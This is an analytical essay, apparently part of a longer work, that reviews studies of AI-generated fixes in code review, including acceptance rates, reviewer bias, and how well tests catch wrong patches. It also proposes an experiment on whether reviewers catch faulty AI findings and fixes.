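Software developers already use screens that show a piece of work, a finding and a suggested fix together. In a code review, comments appear beside the lines they concern, and AI tools often suggest a replacement for those lines.

At Meta, a human reviewer comments on a colleague's code, and an AI model writes a patch (a small change to the code) to address the comment. The colleague can then apply the patch with a click. In most cases the tool shows a patch only after it has passed automatic checks, including tests. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, by Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), describes two randomised trials of the tool in late 2024.

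In the first trial, code spent 5.5 percent longer in review when the patches were visible. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches that the model wrote in response to their comments. For the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens but kept them visible to authors, and reviews took no longer than without the tool. In both trials, authors applied patches for about 11 percent of the comments that called for a code change.

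Maddila and colleagues treat the extra time as an unwanted side effect. Their solution makes sense if authors check the patches carefully, but it removes a second reader. The author has the most to gain from accepting a patch, because they would otherwise have to write the fix. The trials measured time and acceptance, not whether faulty patches got through, so the slower version may have been safer.

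A later model, trained on 64,000 examples, raised the share of applied patches to 19.7 percent. In a separate test on 206 comments, its patches exactly matched the engineers' final code 68 percent of the time. Exact matching is closer to a measure of correctness, but it is strict, because a working patch with a different variable name counts as a mismatch.

### What acceptance rates leave out

Suppose a tool proposes 100 fixes, of which 80 are right. One team accepts 20 right fixes and no wrong ones. Another accepts five right fixes and 15 wrong ones. Both teams have an acceptance rate of 20 percent, but the first was overcautious and the second damaged its code.

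Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with whether a fix works. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who accepted more suggestions in the past are more likely to accept the next one. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers act more often on comments that are concise, contain code and point to specific lines. Depending on the tool, 0.9 to 19.2 percent of the AI comments in that study led to changes, compared with 60 percent of the human comments.

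*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a larger study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5 percent of those made by people. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. This may make the code harder to maintain, but it doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong, because a correct fix sometimes adds a check to the code. Developers might also have rejected good suggestions because they came from an AI.

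In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers change their choice of patch when told that a person wrote one of the options. The analysis covers 79 students and 14 professionals, who examined four real security flaws and chose between two patches for each. Language models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Participants tended to switch to the patch that was labeled as human-written, although most of their written answers did not mention its origin.

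Before participants learned who had written the patches, they preferred those that seemed to preserve the program's functions and whose security fix they understood. Each extra point for either quality on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.5. Participants mentioned security in 45 percent of their explanations and readability or ease of understanding in 36 percent. Although these criteria are sensible, a clear and well-commented patch can still be wrong. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several studies in which people judged code by how readable or plausible it was, or whether it passed tests, instead of whether it was correct.

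The security experiment can't show how often clarity misleads people, because neither choice was a mistake. Iannone and colleagues had tested every patch and reviewed it by hand.

### Running the fixes

Running a fix is a more direct way to assess it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026), Farrag had six language models review short programs in Python and Java. Farrag used one prompt to ask only whether each program met its requirements and another to ask for an explanation and a fix as well, then ran the fixes.

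One program was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers but never finished. Anthropic's Claude Haiku traced the program on 35 and 21, showed that it kept repeating the same step, and fixed it by swapping the order of two values. The repaired program returned 7. A developer who doubts such a finding can check the example by hand.

When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1 percent of their fixes passed the tests. This check is more independent than the one behind RAIL Guard's 96.9 percent pass rate, where the scorer that requested the repair also graded it. But the models also rejected 5.9 percent of the working programs, and some of the edits they proposed broke them. For 100 programs of which ten are faulty, Farrag's rates imply roughly the following:

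| Program | Model's verdict | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Flagged, and the fix passes the tests | 9.2 |
| Faulty | Flagged, but the fix fails | 0.7 |
| Faulty | Passed by mistake | 0.1 |
| Working | Flagged by mistake | 5.3 |
| Working | Passed | 84.7 |

A developer who accepted every fix would repair about nine programs and change five that already worked. How often programs need a fix matters more here than the quality of the fixes. If only one program in 100 were faulty, the developer would make more than six unnecessary changes for each useful one.

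Asking for a fix also raised the share of working programs that the models wrongly rejected, from 3.7 percent with the shorter prompt to 5.9 percent. A company that adds generated fixes to its dashboard may therefore get more false alarms if the same request produces the verdict and the fix.

A fix can pass its tests and still be wrong. On the programs with the most thorough tests, the pass rate was 85.1 percent. Farrag also found that the published code for an earlier study had never run the checks in one of its test sets, so any program could pass them. Further tests then exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the answer key. A "tests passed" label is only useful to a reviewer who knows what the tests cover. A researcher who relies on weak tests will count some bad decisions as good ones.

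The study included no human reviewers, so it shows how good the proposed fixes are but not whether people can pick out the bad ones. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which participants will repair security flaws with and without an LLM's help. They can run one set of tests as often as they like. A hidden set runs after they submit and tries other ways of exploiting the same flaw, to catch "fake fixes" that pass the visible functional tests while the flaw remains.

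In a pilot with eight PhD students, none of the 16 LLM-assisted submissions were fake fixes, while two of the unassisted ones were. The team had expected the opposite, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way. The full study should have 60 participants. It will test whether working with an LLM leads to secure code, which is a broader question than whether reviewers can judge a finished fix on a screen.

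An earlier plan, *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), comes closer. It describes an experiment in which people accept or reject patches from automatic repair tools, including some patches that may be wrong. They are then told that some of the patches came from a specialised security tool, and they can change their decisions. This design can show whether people recognise a wrong fix, but it has no conditions that separate the effect of the fix from the effect of the finding.

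### The untested combination

What is still missing is an experiment in which people see an AI's output, a finding that may be wrong and a fix that may be wrong, and in which researchers then check the version that the reviewer approves. Code review would suit it well because hidden tests can do much of the checking. For the shop's refund replies, policy experts would have to do it. Either way, the reviewers would need a mixture of cases:

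| Original output | Finding | Proposed fix | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | Works | Accept the fix |
| Faulty | Correct | Leaves or adds an error | Edit the fix, write a new one or escalate |
| Good | Wrong | Harmful | Keep the original |
| Faulty | None | None | Find the fault without help |
| Good | None | None | Keep the original |

The third row is the broken-zip case. It matters because a reviewer can go wrong there only by trusting the dashboard.

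Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of five displays. The first would show only the output and the material needed to check it, such as the customer's message and the policy. The second would highlight the relevant evidence, the third would add the score and the finding, and the fourth would add the fix. Comparing the third with the fourth would isolate the effect of the fix. The fifth would match the fourth but hide the finding and the fix until the reviewer had made a first decision. Jain and colleagues cite this approach as a way to reduce overreliance.

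The main result would be the share of final outputs that are correct, as judged by tests or by experts who don't know which display the reviewer used. Researchers should also report how often reviewers accept wrong fixes, replace good originals and miss faults, because a display could reduce one kind of error while increasing another. They should record time and confidence too, since the linked checklist in the Magentic-UI study made people more confident about wrong outputs without helping them catch more.

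Suppose reviewers accept 30 percent of wrong fixes with one display and 20 percent with another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions on wrong fixes per group. Decisions by the same person aren't fully independent. If each reviewer judged eight wrong fixes and the correlation between their decisions were 0.1, the number would rise to:

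290 × (1 + 7 × 0.1) ≈ 493 decisions, or about 62 reviewers per group

Five groups would need about 310 people, far more than most of the dashboard studies have had but fewer than Adam and colleagues recruited.

It is harder to choose how many of the fixes should be wrong. If half are, reviewers will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. If only 7 percent are, roughly the failure rate that Farrag found for faulty programs, each reviewer would have to judge about 115 fixes to see eight wrong ones. Spreading the work over several days would make this feasible and show whether reviewers become less careful over time or, like the fact-checkers, improve until the display no longer helps them.

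On the last day, everyone should review some outputs without seeing any findings or fixes. If people who had used the full dashboard then missed the same faults as the judge, they would have learned the judge's mistakes from the display.
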